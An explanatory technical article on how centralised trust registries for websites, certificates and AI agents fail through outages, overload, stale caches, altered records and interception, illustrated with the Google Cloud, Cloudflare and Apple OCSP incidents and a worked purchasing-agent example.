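# How centralised trust registries fail: outages, overload, stale copies, corrupted records and interception

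## What a trust registry does and how a client depends on it

A trust registry is a service that stores and supplies judgements about whether to trust a named party, such as a website, a network, a software tool or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little human supervision. Another program, the client, queries the registry about the party and acts on the answer. Such services existed before AI agents. Mail servers have long checked blocklists before accepting a message, and web browsers have checked lists of withdrawn certificates before opening an encrypted connection. Registries for AI agents have appeared mostly since 2025.

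A registry is centralised when one operator decides what its records contain, even if it runs on many machines. InformatiqueNews' *DNS-AID transforme le DNS en annuaire pour agents IA*, a French trade-press article from June 2026, describes agent registries from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and IBM as useful but centralised, and in most cases tied to the seller's own ecosystem. A single operator can correct a record once for every client, but a fault or break-in at that operator also affects every client. The service can stop answering, slow down under too many requests, leave clients with old copies or hold false records, and an attacker on the network can replace its answers before they reach the client.

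### Why a client asks an outside service

An autonomous client often cannot judge a stranger from the exchange itself. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a look-alike web domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The certificate proves only that someone controls that domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier. A human buyer might telephone the supplier or ask a colleague, but the agent is working from messages that the impostor wrote.

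The company could instead give every agent a fixed list of approved suppliers, which is sensible for a handful of stable partners. But when a thief steals a supplier's key or a supplier stops delivering, someone has to notice and send every agent a new list. A registry can pool reports from many buyers and withdraw trust in one place. Withdrawing trust given earlier is called revocation, and it provides much of a registry's safety value.

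### Identity and trust

A client has to establish who another party is and, separately, whether to deal with it. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its certificate stays valid and its address still works, so the client can still identify it. But the auditors never examined the code now running, so the audit no longer gives the client a reason to trust the supplier.

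Most established services deal with identity. Clients use certificate revocation services to check whether the issuer of a certificate has withdrawn it. A client either downloads a certificate revocation list (CRL) or asks about one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key, so revoking it withdraws a proof of identity. Address holders use the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to publish routing records that specify which network may announce a given block of internet addresses, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict them. These records cover identity and an entitlement but not conduct, so a network with accurate records may still send spam. The official MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced.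 It checks that a publisher controls the name under which a server appears, and leaves ratings to mirrors, which copy its catalogue and answer clients in its place.

Bot scores belong to the second question. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, scores incoming requests from 1 to 99. A low score means the sender is probably a program, and each site's owner decides what to block. The score is a judgement based on behaviour and doesn't require knowing the sender's name.

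SecureAuth (2026), an identity-security company, supplies both kinds of answer. Its free public registry covers widely used business AI agents and gives each one a trust score, details of its verified identity and advice on safe deployment. Security staff are meant to read it before they approve an agent, so they have a chance to catch a wrong score before it does harm. SecureAuth also describes a product that acts without human review. It checks every request made through OAuth, a standard by which one online service gives another limited access, against a registry of vetted organisations, and blocks unknown parties by default. Removing a partner from the registry cuts off all of that partner's connections, and a mistaken removal would do so just as quickly. The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an early working draft, also provides for automatic decisions. A trust score accompanies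 an agent's identity, and gateways and other agents use it to decide on routing and authority.

### One lookup, step by step

This example uses an invented company that runs 1,000 purchasing agents. Each agent deals with 50 suppliers and accepts a supplier if a trust registry rates it at 70 or more out of 100. The agent keeps each rating for 300 seconds. It takes 10 actions a second, such as price requests, orders or payments, each with one supplier. The set-up combines numeric scores of the sort SecureAuth publishes with the signed, short-lived answers of the Agent Name Service. Today these mostly exist separately.

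Suppose one of these agents wants to order from a supplier called Northgate Paper. It starts with a name taken from a purchase order or a search result, and the registry can answer only for the name it receives. If the name is wrong, every later step may work perfectly and return accurate information about a different company.

The agent sends the supplier's name to the registry. This request for one record, made when the client needs it, is called a lookup. The registry returns a record containing the supplier's name, rating (82, say) and public key, the date of issue, and the registry's digital signature over all of these. The registry signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an attacker changes the 82 to a 92 on the way, the check fails. The agent must already have the registry's public key before the lookup, because an attacker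 who forged the record could send a matching key with it.

Next the agent compares the score of 82 with its threshold of 70 and accepts. The comparison turns a graded judgement into a yes or no. A supplier whose score slips from 71 to 69 has barely changed, but every agent with the same threshold stops buying from it after seeing the new score.

The agent then stores the record in its cache, which is its own collection of earlier answers. For the record's lifetime, here 300 seconds, it uses the stored copy and does not ask again. (Engineers call the lifetime a TTL, for "time to live".) The saving is large. If every action needed a lookup, the company's agents would send the registry 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 requests a second. With caches, each agent asks about each of its 50 suppliers at most once in 300 seconds, so the whole company sends at most

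1,000 × 50 ÷ 300 ≈ 167 requests a second.

The tradeoff is that an agent that stays with the same supplier for the full five minutes may rely on one answer for up to 3,000 consecutive actions.

Finally, the purchasing agent connects to Northgate's sales agent and requires it to prove that it holds the private key that matches the public key in the record. Without this proof, the purchasing agent would have Northgate's rating but might be connected to someone else. Once it has the proof, the purchasing agent places the order.

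### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail a lookup of this kind for AI agents, modelled on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory that turns names into network addresses. To join, an agent submits a description of itself and a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks the agent against the registry's rules, a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to its key, and the registry stores the description and the certificate.

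To reach an agent, a client sends the agent's name, which encodes the communication protocol, the agent, its main skill, its provider and its version. The service finds the matching entries, picks the highest version that suits the request, and fetches a record containing data, a signature and a certificate. The record must then pass three checks: its signature must verify against the registry's public key, its certificate must trace back to an authority the client already trusts, and a CRL or OCSP lookup must show that the certificate has not been revoked. If any check fails, the result is an error instead of an address. Every answer must carry a lifetime, after which the client must fetch the record again. The recommended default is 300 seconds, but a registry may choose another figure if its agents change their settings more or less often, or if its security policy requires it.

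The published design has gaps that affect how it fails. Its procedure for checking certificates has a branch for a revoked certificate but none for a revocation service that does not reply, so, read literally, it lets the lookup continue without a reply. The text requires a lifetime with each answer, but the response format has fields only for the address, the signature and the certificate, and none for a lifetime or a date. In the description of the lookup, the service verifies the record before passing it on, while in the security section the client verifies the signature. Only the client's own check protects it against an attacker between the client and the service.

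Huang and colleagues compare a centralised registry with several distributed ones. They rate the centralised version as simple, cheap and quick to respond but low in fault tolerance, call it a "single point of failure", and recommend it for smaller or private deployments. Their comparison understates how hard it is to tell whether the distributed versions would fail less often in practice.

Courtney and colleagues revised the design in April 2026 to tie each agent to a web domain that its operator controls. The registration authority tests that control before it admits the agent. Each agent gets one certificate for the domain and another for its software version, so changing the code requires a new registration. The authority also records every registration and revocation in a transparency log, a public append-only list in which others can detect altered entries. A client can choose among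 three levels of checking. At Bronze, it validates only the certificate. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint that the operator publishes in DNS, and at Gold, it also checks for proof that the registration is in the log. If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to the Silver checks and records that it did so. The new version also requires signatures to carry a timestamp, which partly closes the gap in the earlier format.

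The draft also sets a target of 5 minutes for a revocation to show up in the lists and status replies for version certificates. The registration authority and the monitoring service should be up 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The table of requirements has no uptime figure for the log, although clients at the Gold level need to reach it. An outage at the registration authority does less harm to existing agents, since they can keep connecting to each other until their certificates expire.

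Neither version of the registry rates anyone. The 2025 paper leaves reputation scores to future work, and its nearest substitute is testing what agents claim they can do. For example, the registry may send a text with a known answer to an agent that claims to recognise sentiment, and a wrong reply can lead to further tests or loss of registration. Courtney and colleagues limit the registry to the question "Who are you?" Outside assessors provide evidence about audits, while evidence about behaviour, such as completed payments and disputes, goes to a separate service called a Trust Index, which computes a numeric evaluation and returns it as a signed credential. The purchasing agents' rating of 82 would come from such a service.

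Under the April draft, ANS can detect only some changes in who controls an agent, though its supporters sometimes promise more. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier that buys the procurement agent its customer relies on, keeps the software and the domain name, and steers the agent towards the supplier's own products. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, a domain registrar that contributed to the standard, argues that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's ownership has changed. The draft relies on three signals of a new controller: a repeated test of domain control, a change in the domain's public registration data, and a second operator registering under the same domain. If the buyer leaves the registered owner and the operator's account unchanged, none of these signals has to appear. A registry could then correctly confirm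 the agent's identity every time while the agent worked against its user.

As of late 2026 ANS is an open project with early users. It began as drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The first draft, by Huang and colleagues, has expired, and its April 2026 replacement was due to expire on 15 October. Such drafts have no formal standing at the IETF, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. On 10 November 2026 the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026) lists seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations. One early user is AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, whose directory of agents can now check an ANS identity. Platforms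 that receive requests from agents still have to build in this check themselves. According to It's FOSS, GoDaddy staff hold three of the five steering committee seats, but the charter bars any company from holding half or more after the first election, which is due within 12 months.

### What the client needs from an answer

A lookup protects the purchasing agent only if the agent gets an answer, the record is correct and current, and the agent has proof that it came from the registry. A record is correct if it matches what the operator concluded under its own procedures, and current if the operator has not changed that conclusion since.

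When any of these is missing, the client can make two kinds of error. It can trust a party that it would have refused if it had a correct and current record (a false acceptance), or refuse one that it would have trusted (a false refusal). Defining the errors this way separates a failure of the registry from a poor choice of threshold.

| Failure | What the client lacks | What a purchasing agent may do |
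|---|---|---|
| The registry is down or overloaded | An answer | Refuse a supplier rated 82 (false refusal) or buy from one rated 35 (false acceptance), depending on its rule for silence |
| The cached copy is out of date | A current record | Buy from a supplier whose rating has just fallen from 82 to 35 (false acceptance) or refuse one that has risen from 60 to 75 (false refusal) |
| An attacker has altered the record or taken over the registry's authority to issue it | A correct record | Buy from a supplier whose 35 now reads 82 (false acceptance) or refuse one whose 82 now reads 35 (false refusal) |
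| An attacker on the network supplies the answer | Proof of origin | Act on a forged rating, high or low, if it skips the signature check (either error) |

The signature proves only that the record came from the registry. If an intruder changes a rating inside the registry's database, the registry signs the false figure and the client's signature check succeeds. An old record's signature also stays valid, so an attacker who cannot forge records can still save today's answer and deliver it next week, which is called replay. The client can detect a replay only if the signed part of the record includes a date or similar mark of freshness and the client checks it. The same attacker can also block the registry's replies, leaving the client with no answer.

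A stricter threshold doesn't help much either, because an attacker who can write a rating of 82 can just as easily write 95. If the company raises its minimum from 70 to 80, its agents will turn away more mediocre suppliers along with some decent ones.

The harm from each error depends on the action. Asking a dishonest supplier for a price wastes a moment, but a payment to one may never be recovered. A single false refusal delays an order, but if all 1,000 agents refuse their suppliers at once, the company stops buying. A client therefore has reason to choose, for each action, what to do when the registry does not answer. It can go ahead (fail open), refuse (fail closed), or use the last known answer even if that has expired.

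## When the registry gives no answer

A trust registry is unavailable to a client if the client asks for a record and has no usable answer by the time it must act. The definition is based on what the client receives because the operator's machines can be running and replying normally while a broken network link blocks the reply, or while the record arrives without its rating. In either case, the purchasing agent from the earlier example cannot tell whether Northgate Paper still has its rating of 82.

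### No reply, a slow reply, an error and an empty value

Sometimes the agent's request gets no reply, or its own computer reports at once that it cannot connect. The registry may also accept the connection but take a long time to respond. There is no way to tell whether an answer is about to arrive, and without a limit on the wait the agent would hang, neither buying nor refusing. Its programmers therefore have to set a limit, called a timeout, after which the agent treats a slow reply as no reply.

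An error is a prompt reply that reports a failed lookup and carries no record. Web services identify the failure with a numbered code, such as 503 when the service is unavailable, 500 when something inside it broke, and 429 when the client has sent too many requests. Clients may have to handle these cases differently. Google Cloud, for instance, has a service called Service Control that other servers check before carrying out a customer's request. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting*, a server that cannot reach Service Control may either ignore the failure or reject the request with a 503. If Service Control replies with a 500, the server has no more information about the customer, but it should pass the 500 on, so the customer's request fails.

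An empty value is harder to notice. The reply arrives on time and in the right format, perhaps even with a valid signature, but the rating field is blank or holds a placeholder such as 0. Software that expects a number may read the blank as zero and carry on with the comparison. The client learns nothing about the supplier from an empty rating, whereas if the registry replies that it has no record of the supplier, the client can apply a rule the company has already set for unknown suppliers.

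### Three policies in a one-hour outage

When the registry doesn't answer, the client goes ahead (fails open), refuses (fails closed) or compares the last known answer with the threshold as usual. People who write about web browsers call failing open "soft-fail" and failing closed "hard-fail".

Suppose the purchasing company's registry stops answering at noon and comes back at one o'clock. The 1,000 agents would normally take 36 million actions in that hour, and in this example they divide those actions evenly among the same 50 suppliers. At noon, 49 suppliers are rated 82 and one, which often fails to deliver, is rated 35. At ten past twelve, the registry's staff learn that another supplier has stopped delivering. They lower its rating to 35, but no client can fetch the new rating.

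For the first few minutes the choice of policy matters little. The cached records are between 0 and 300 seconds old at noon, so they expire one after another, after 150 seconds on average, and by five past twelve none is still valid. After that the policy decides every action. If the agents keep trying at their normal rate, the errors over the hour are:

| Policy | False refusals | False acceptances |
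|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | about 33.2 million | none |
| Fail open | none | about 1.29 million |
| Last known answer | none | 600,000 |

Agents that fail open deal 690,000 times with the supplier that was rated 35 throughout, and 600,000 times with the one whose rating fell during the outage. Agents that use the last known answer keep refusing the first supplier because they still have its rating of 35, so they are wrong only about the second.

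The table counts an unsent price request and a payment to a firm that will never deliver as one error each, but 33 million false refusals may cost the company less than a few hundred false acceptances. The example also includes no new suppliers, which makes relying on the last known answer look better than it otherwise would. An agent that meets a supplier for the first time at half past twelve has no earlier answer to use, so it must fail open or fail closed. Also, the longer the outage, the more ratings will have changed since the agents last asked.

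### How much downtime to expect

Operators usually state availability as a percentage of time, which does not show how long each outage lasts. The target for the Agent Name Service's registration authority is 99.9 per cent, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. During a one-minute outage, only a fifth of the agents' cached records expire, and the agents can fetch those again a moment later. If all 43 minutes fall in a single outage, every cached record expires before it ends.

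A client may need several services for one decision, such as a name directory, a trust registry, a revocation service, a transparency log and a payment provider. If it needs all five, each is up 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all five are up at a given moment is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995.

That is 99.5 per cent, or about 3 hours and 36 minutes of downtime a month.

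Services that share a supplier do not fail independently. On 12 June 2025, a worldwide Google Cloud outage also disrupted Persona, a company that verifies people's identities for other businesses. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists verifications among the affected functions. If all five services ran on one cloud and failed only when it failed, total downtime would drop back to 43 minutes a month. But the client would lose all five at once, and possibly its planned substitute too.

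### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Service Control checks that each incoming request is authorised, complies with policy and is within the customer's usage quota. It is not a trust registry, but servers rely on it much as clients rely on a registry. Copies of the service run in every region, each reading policies from a regional database.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reposts in full Google's incident report, which traces the failure to a feature that engineers added on 29 May. They released the code region by region as a precaution, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. The code did not handle faulty data. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy record with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted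 and crashed again. Customers' requests failed with 503 errors.

Google ran copies of the service in many places, which would have protected it against a fire or a power cut but not against a bad record, because every copy received the same record. A trust registry with mirrors around the world would have the same weakness if one malformed record could crash the software that reads it.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code path everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered. In the large region us-central-1, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all had to read, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. A client that relied on that page to tell whether the lack of response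 was an ordinary fault would have learned nothing for most of that hour.

Service Control failed closed because it crashed, apparently not because anyone at Google had chosen to refuse customers' requests. Google later promised to split it into parts so that each function "is isolated and fails open", and the service could keep handling requests when one check fails. It also promised to spread future policy changes gradually, so that engineers can catch a bad one early.

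Failing open does little harm when the check is for quotas, because some customers simply use more than their share for an hour. It is much riskier for authorisation, because a request from someone with no right to make it might succeed. Google's promise does not distinguish between the two. A company that copied it for a trust registry would need to make that distinction, because a registry's answers are closer to authorisation than to quotas.

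### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's outage five months later began in a system that produces ratings. Cloudflare calculates its bot scores with a machine-learning model that reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to tell programs from people. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded the scoring software's limit of 200 features.

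For a while only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers first suspected an attack. The fault began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a newer version of its proxy, the program that passes visitors' requests to a website. The oversized file stopped the newer version, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but could not calculate scores, so it gave every request a score of zero. Sites that used the scores to block bots then turned away large numbers of real users.

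Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot score* explains that a score of zero means the system did not evaluate the request, and warns customers not to take it as a sign that the request is safe or human. According to Cloudflare's *Bot signals*, scores from 2 to 29 mean "likely automated", but a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero. In November, these sites blocked requests that had not been evaluated. On ordinary days, zeros come from Cloudflare's internal requests and from requests that another feature has already dealt with, so a site's owner could run such a rule for months without noticing the mistake.

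Mistaking missing data for a real answer can make a client too strict or too lenient. A purchasing agent that reads a missing rating as 0 refuses the supplier, because 0 is below the required 70. If the registry published a risk score instead, with high numbers for dangerous suppliers, the agent would read 0 as excellent and buy. A client that downloads an empty revocation list would treat everyone as still trusted. In each case, the client fails open or closed because of how someone wrote a comparison, not because anyone chose that policy. The remedy is for the registry to send a separate field that states whether a rating exists, and for the client to check this field, and that the number is in range, before it compares anything. The company must then decide what its agents do when no rating exists.

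Other Cloudflare products responded to the same fault differently. Its email filter lost a source of sender reputation data and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, which amounts to failing open. Its login product, Access, failed closed for new visitors, letting none of them reach the protected application without logging in. People who had already logged in could continue because Access relied on its earlier decision about them. To end the outage, engineers stopped the new files and manually restored an earlier one, in effect applying the last known answer to the whole network.

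Cloudflare has since made this automatic. *Code Orange*, its account of the repairs it completed in spring 2026, calls the approach "fail stale". Software that receives unreadable data keeps its previous version. If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on a choice made for each product. Bot scoring would now fail open, which is reasonable because a few hours of unwanted automated traffic usually do less harm than shutting out a site's customers, but the balance of harms is different for a registry that guards payments.

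Aaron Turner of IANS Research told the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours to stay online. During this time, which was longer than the outage itself, the sites lost Cloudflare's filter against common attacks on web applications. Turner thought some of their developers had come to rely on that filter. One company he was helping saw a huge rise in logged activity and was still working out how much of it was malicious. Turner did not report a break-in. Many other site owners could not bypass Cloudflare because the outage had also cut them off from the control panel they needed to make the change.

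### Apple's slow certificate responder, 12 November 2020

When a user opens an app on a Mac, macOS may check with Apple's OCSP server, or responder, whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. Apple designed this check to fail open because, as CryptoHack points out, nobody could otherwise open an app without an internet connection.

On the day Apple released a new version of macOS, apps on many Macs took minutes to open or would not open at all. The trouble lasted several hours. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of accounts from developers and users, includes the explanation that the responder still accepted connections but had become extremely slow, so the Macs kept waiting instead of giving up and opening the app. Users found that disconnecting from the internet solved the problem, because a Mac that could not reach the responder at all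 opened the app, as intended.

Apple blamed two faults in its own configuration, one of which had stopped Macs from keeping copies of earlier answers. Each app launch could then send another request to a server that was already having trouble responding.

A short timeout would have prevented most of the harm, but one that is too short causes other failures. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, reported in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) that successful OCSP checks took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. An average so far above the median means that a minority of successful checks took much longer, and a browser that gave up after half a second would have discarded many of those good answers. A purchasing agent that checks 50 suppliers one after another, waiting up to 30 seconds for each answer, can be delayed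 25 minutes by a slow registry. A one-second limit reduces the maximum delay to 50 seconds. After several timeouts in a row, the agent can also stop querying the registry for a minute or so and apply its outage policy immediately, although it will then be slower to notice that the registry has recovered.

Some Mac users avoided the delay by adding a line to a system file to block Apple's responder. After the service recovered, a notice quoted in Scripting OS X's *Weekly News Summary for Admins* (2020) reminded administrators to remove the line. If they forgot, the Mac stopped checking for revoked developer certificates and showed no error message.

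Apple promised that within a year it would add "strong protections against server failure", an encrypted version of the check and a setting to turn it off. Nine months later, Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no further outages but no sign of the new setting. In September 2023 Apple deleted the promises from its support page, as *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) recorded. Soon after the incident, though, a developer noticed that Macs had begun to keep answers for about half a day instead of five minutes. This makes a short outage almost harmless, but a Mac may take half a day to detect that a developer has lost Apple's trust.

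### Whether refusing is the safe default

Security engineers often recommend failing closed, which means refusing the other party until the registry is back, unless there is a reason not to. They argue that without an answer from the registry, the client does not know whether the party is safe. Wrongly trusting it may cause a permanent loss, while wrongly refusing it causes only a delay. An attacker may also be able to cause the lack of response, and a client that goes ahead anyway lets the attacker past the check.

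A large payment fits this reasoning well. Let p be the chance that the supplier is one the agent would have refused, L the loss if the agent wrongly accepts, and D the cost of wrongly refusing. Going ahead costs p × L on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × D, so the agent should refuse when

p > D ÷ (L + D).

For a payment of $50,000 where a delay would cost $200, the agent should refuse if p is above 0.4 per cent. If one supplier in 50 is bad, p is 2 per cent, so the agent should refuse. For a price request, where a wasted request costs 10 cents and a missed quotation costs $2, the agent should refuse only if p is above 95 per cent. A company therefore has good reason to fail closed for payments and open for price requests during the same registry outage, rather than use a single default for both.

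Whether refusal causes only a delay depends on what the client controls. An agent that runs the cooling of a chemical reactor might consult a registry before it accepts readings from a temperature sensor. If the registry stops responding and the agent fails closed, it either runs the cooling without temperature readings or shuts the plant's valves when doing so is dangerous. Refusing a payment is what engineers call fail-safe, because it leaves the system in its least harmful state, but cutting off a reactor's sensors is not. For such a machine, it is usually better to rely on the registry's last known answer, so that the agent keeps trusting the sensors it already uses and refuses any new device. The drawback is that the agent also keeps trusting any old sensor that an attacker takes over during the outage.

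A failed check can also stop many products at once. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disabled a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini language models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) and its later incident record show that customers in US regions and on the global service had higher error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Products built on the models also failed, including an AI agent that handles Google's own customer support. Returning errors was probably better than returning unfiltered answers, but a company whose agents all depend on such a check needs another way to do urgent work during a two-hour failure.

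These incidents give the least support to the assumption that the refusal stays in force. Site owners bypassed Cloudflare, Mac users blocked Apple's responder, and MediaPost reports that Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but in each of them people who could not work found a way round the check within hours. The amount of protection they lost depended on how they did it. Google's engineers had already built a switch that turned off one kind of policy without affecting the rest of the service. The site owners had no such switch and removed all of Cloudflare's protection, so failing closed left their sites more exposed than if only the bot filter had failed open.

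A company that wants its agents to fail closed should therefore prepare an override that covers few actions, expires by itself and leaves a record. The override also has to work when the main system doesn't. Cloudflare's staff normally reach their own tools through Cloudflare's products, so an outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to repair it. Cloudflare has since built separate emergency access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using it in April 2026. However, a thief who gets hold of an override can switch off the check at will.

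### Why browsers ignored failed checks

By contrast, when Langley wrote in 2012, all the major desktop web browsers contacted revocation services but opened the page anyway if the check ended in a network error.

They had practical reasons. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley points out that lookups often fail by chance, and that hotel networks commonly block them until a guest has logged in, which may itself require a secure page. Failing closed would also have made the revocation services attractive targets, because an attacker could have taken many websites offline by flooding one service. The certificate companies that run these services might not have been able to afford the defence. Likewise, if the purchasing company's agents fail closed, a competitor or extortionist can stop all its buying by flooding the registry, without touching the company's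 own systems.

Yet Langley also thought that checks which fail open were useless for the web. An attacker can use a revoked certificate only by intercepting traffic between the user and the website. Someone who runs a fake wireless network, or a government that controls the cables into a country, can normally block the revocation lookup as well. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate. Langley compared such a check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who has hijacked only the website's address may be unable to block the lookup. They can still attach an official answer from before the revocation, which remains valid for days, or get a new certificate from another issuer.

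The purchasing agent example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose one supplier in 50 is dishonest and one lookup in a thousand fails by accident. If no dishonest supplier can interfere with lookups, the chance that a supplier is dishonest stays at 2 per cent after a failed lookup. If every dishonest supplier blocks the lookup, then in 50,000 dealings about 1,000 lookups are blocked and only 49 fail by accident, so the chance that a failed lookup concerns a dishonest supplier is 95 per cent. Even if only one dishonest supplier in a hundred can block lookups, the chance is 18 per cent, far above the 0.4 per cent at which the agent should refuse the large payment.

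*Deja vu macOS hits OCSP hurdles* describes how Helme, a security researcher, blocked all revocation lookups on a home network. Every device carried on as before, which shows how completely these clients tolerated getting no answer. The test cannot show how many revoked certificates they accepted as a result, because a client that fails open gives no sign of it.

Langley's objection is weaker when the attacker does not control the client's network, an exception Langley makes for signed software. A criminal can email a malicious program to someone far away without being able to interfere with that person's connection to the revocation service. The lookup will normally succeed and show that the certificate has been revoked, so even a check that fails open forces the criminal to intercept traffic as well. Apple's check had some value for the same reason, even though it failed open.

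The look-alike supplier that sends the purchasing company a false invoice is in the same position as the criminal with the email. It can write to the agent but usually cannot block the agent's lookups, so on most days a check that fails open would still catch it. But it can prepare its invoices and wait to send them all in the hour when the registry is down. Outages of large services become public within minutes, and Turner expected criminals to notice when a shop they had been watching dropped Cloudflare's protection. If the company's agents fail open for payments, the share of dishonest dealings during that hour will be higher than the 2 per cent assumed for an ordinary day.

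## Rate limits and overload when many clients ask at once

A working registry can still leave clients without an answer. Under rate limiting, it deliberately refuses some requests, usually because a client has used up its allowance for a given period. Under overload, requests arrive faster than the registry can serve them, so answers come late or not at all. In an outage, by contrast, the registry would not answer even if only one client asked.

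Repeating a request does little harm during an outage, but during an overload it adds to the load. After a rate-limit refusal, the client should wait until its allowance renews. A web service can mark such a refusal with the code 429, but a timeout looks the same in an overload as in an outage, so it is safer to treat every timeout as a possible overload.

### Why agents ask at the same moment

A company's agents often need records at the same moment because they run the same software on the same schedule. Requests from people are more spread out, since people start work and open web pages at different times.

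The purchasing company's 1,000 agents normally send about 167 lookups a second. Suppose the registry allows the company 200 a second. That is a fifth more than it needs, as long as the cached records expire at different times. One morning the company installs an update and restarts all its agents together, which empties their caches. Each agent works through its 50 suppliers in about five seconds, so almost at once the fleet needs

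1,000 × 50 = 50,000 records,

and fetching them at the permitted rate takes

50,000 ÷ 200 = 250 seconds.

The average record arrives after 125 seconds. While they wait, the agents attempt about 1.25 million actions without a rating. If they fail closed, they refuse all of these, although most involve good suppliers. If they fail open and one supplier in 50 is bad, they wrongly accept about 25,000. They can use the last known answer only if they saved their old records somewhere that survives a restart.

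The surge then repeats every 300 seconds. The first records expire 300 seconds after the restart and the last ones after 550, so the company again sends 200 requests a second for 250 seconds, then almost none for 50 seconds. For five-sixths of the time it has no allowance left for a new supplier. A faster registry would make the surges sharper. If it answered all 50,000 requests within five seconds, the company would send them all again five minutes later, at 10,000 a second.

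Any outage longer than five minutes has the same effect, because every cached record has expired by then. Google had a similar restart surge in June 2025.

Clients that copy a whole catalogue cause a different kind of surge. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the MCP Registry, mirrors and marketplaces are expected to copy its list of servers about once an hour, one page of results at a time, and the registry has no uptime guarantee. In an invented example, a catalogue has 20,000 entries with 100 to a page, so one full copy needs 200 requests. If 1,000 clients each start a copy on the hour, they send 200,000 requests, which would occupy a registry that handles 200 a second for almost 17 minutes. An agent that reads every entry before it picks a tool sends as many requests as a mirror making a full copy.

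### How retries multiply the load

Programmers usually make a client repeat a failed request, because many failures are brief and the second attempt succeeds. If each attempt fails with probability f and the client tries up to four times, it sends on average

1 + f + f² + f³

requests for each record. When 1 per cent of attempts fail, that is about 1.01 requests, and nobody notices the extra load. When half fail, it is almost 1.9. The purchasing company has room for only a fifth more than its usual demand, so its retries alone exceed the limit once about 17 per cent of attempts fail.

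The multiplication is much worse when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose an agent sends its lookup to a gateway inside the company, the gateway passes it to the registry's front end, and the front end queries a database. If each of the three tries up to four times and the database keeps failing, one lookup can produce

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

requests to the database. At 167 lookups a second, the database would face about 10,700 requests a second at the very time it cannot handle 167. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, gives the same figure of 64 for a web page with three such layers, and advises engineers to avoid retrying at more than one level. If only the front end retries, the maximum falls to four, but the agent then gives up after a single network fault between it and the gateway.

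Whether retries can keep an overload going depends on how much of the registry's capacity each failure takes up. If the registry can refuse a request with almost no work, it still answers 200 a second however many it refuses, and the backlog clears. But if it does most of the work before the request fails, or if its machines crash, retries use up the capacity it needs to recover. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing demand to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, demand has to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart without crashing again.

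### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern and described it in general terms in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, drawing on years of running large systems. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the event has ended, so it stays busy but completes very little useful work. Before the event, the system is in what they call a vulnerable state, in which it can handle its normal load but could not recover from a large enough shock.

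The purchasing company's restart would cause such a failure if the registry had no rate limit. Suppose the registry can answer 200 requests a second, takes them in order of arrival and keeps processing requests after clients have stopped waiting. Each agent waits two seconds and then asks again. The registry answers about 400 of the 50,000 requests in time. The other 49,600 time out, and the agents send them again, behind the originals in the queue. The registry spends the next four minutes on requests that have already timed out, and by the time it reaches the repeats, those have timed out too. Normal demand is 167 requests a second, which the registry could serve, but the overload continues until someone clears the queue or stops the retries. With a limit that refuses excess requests with little processing, the same restart would be over in 250 seconds.

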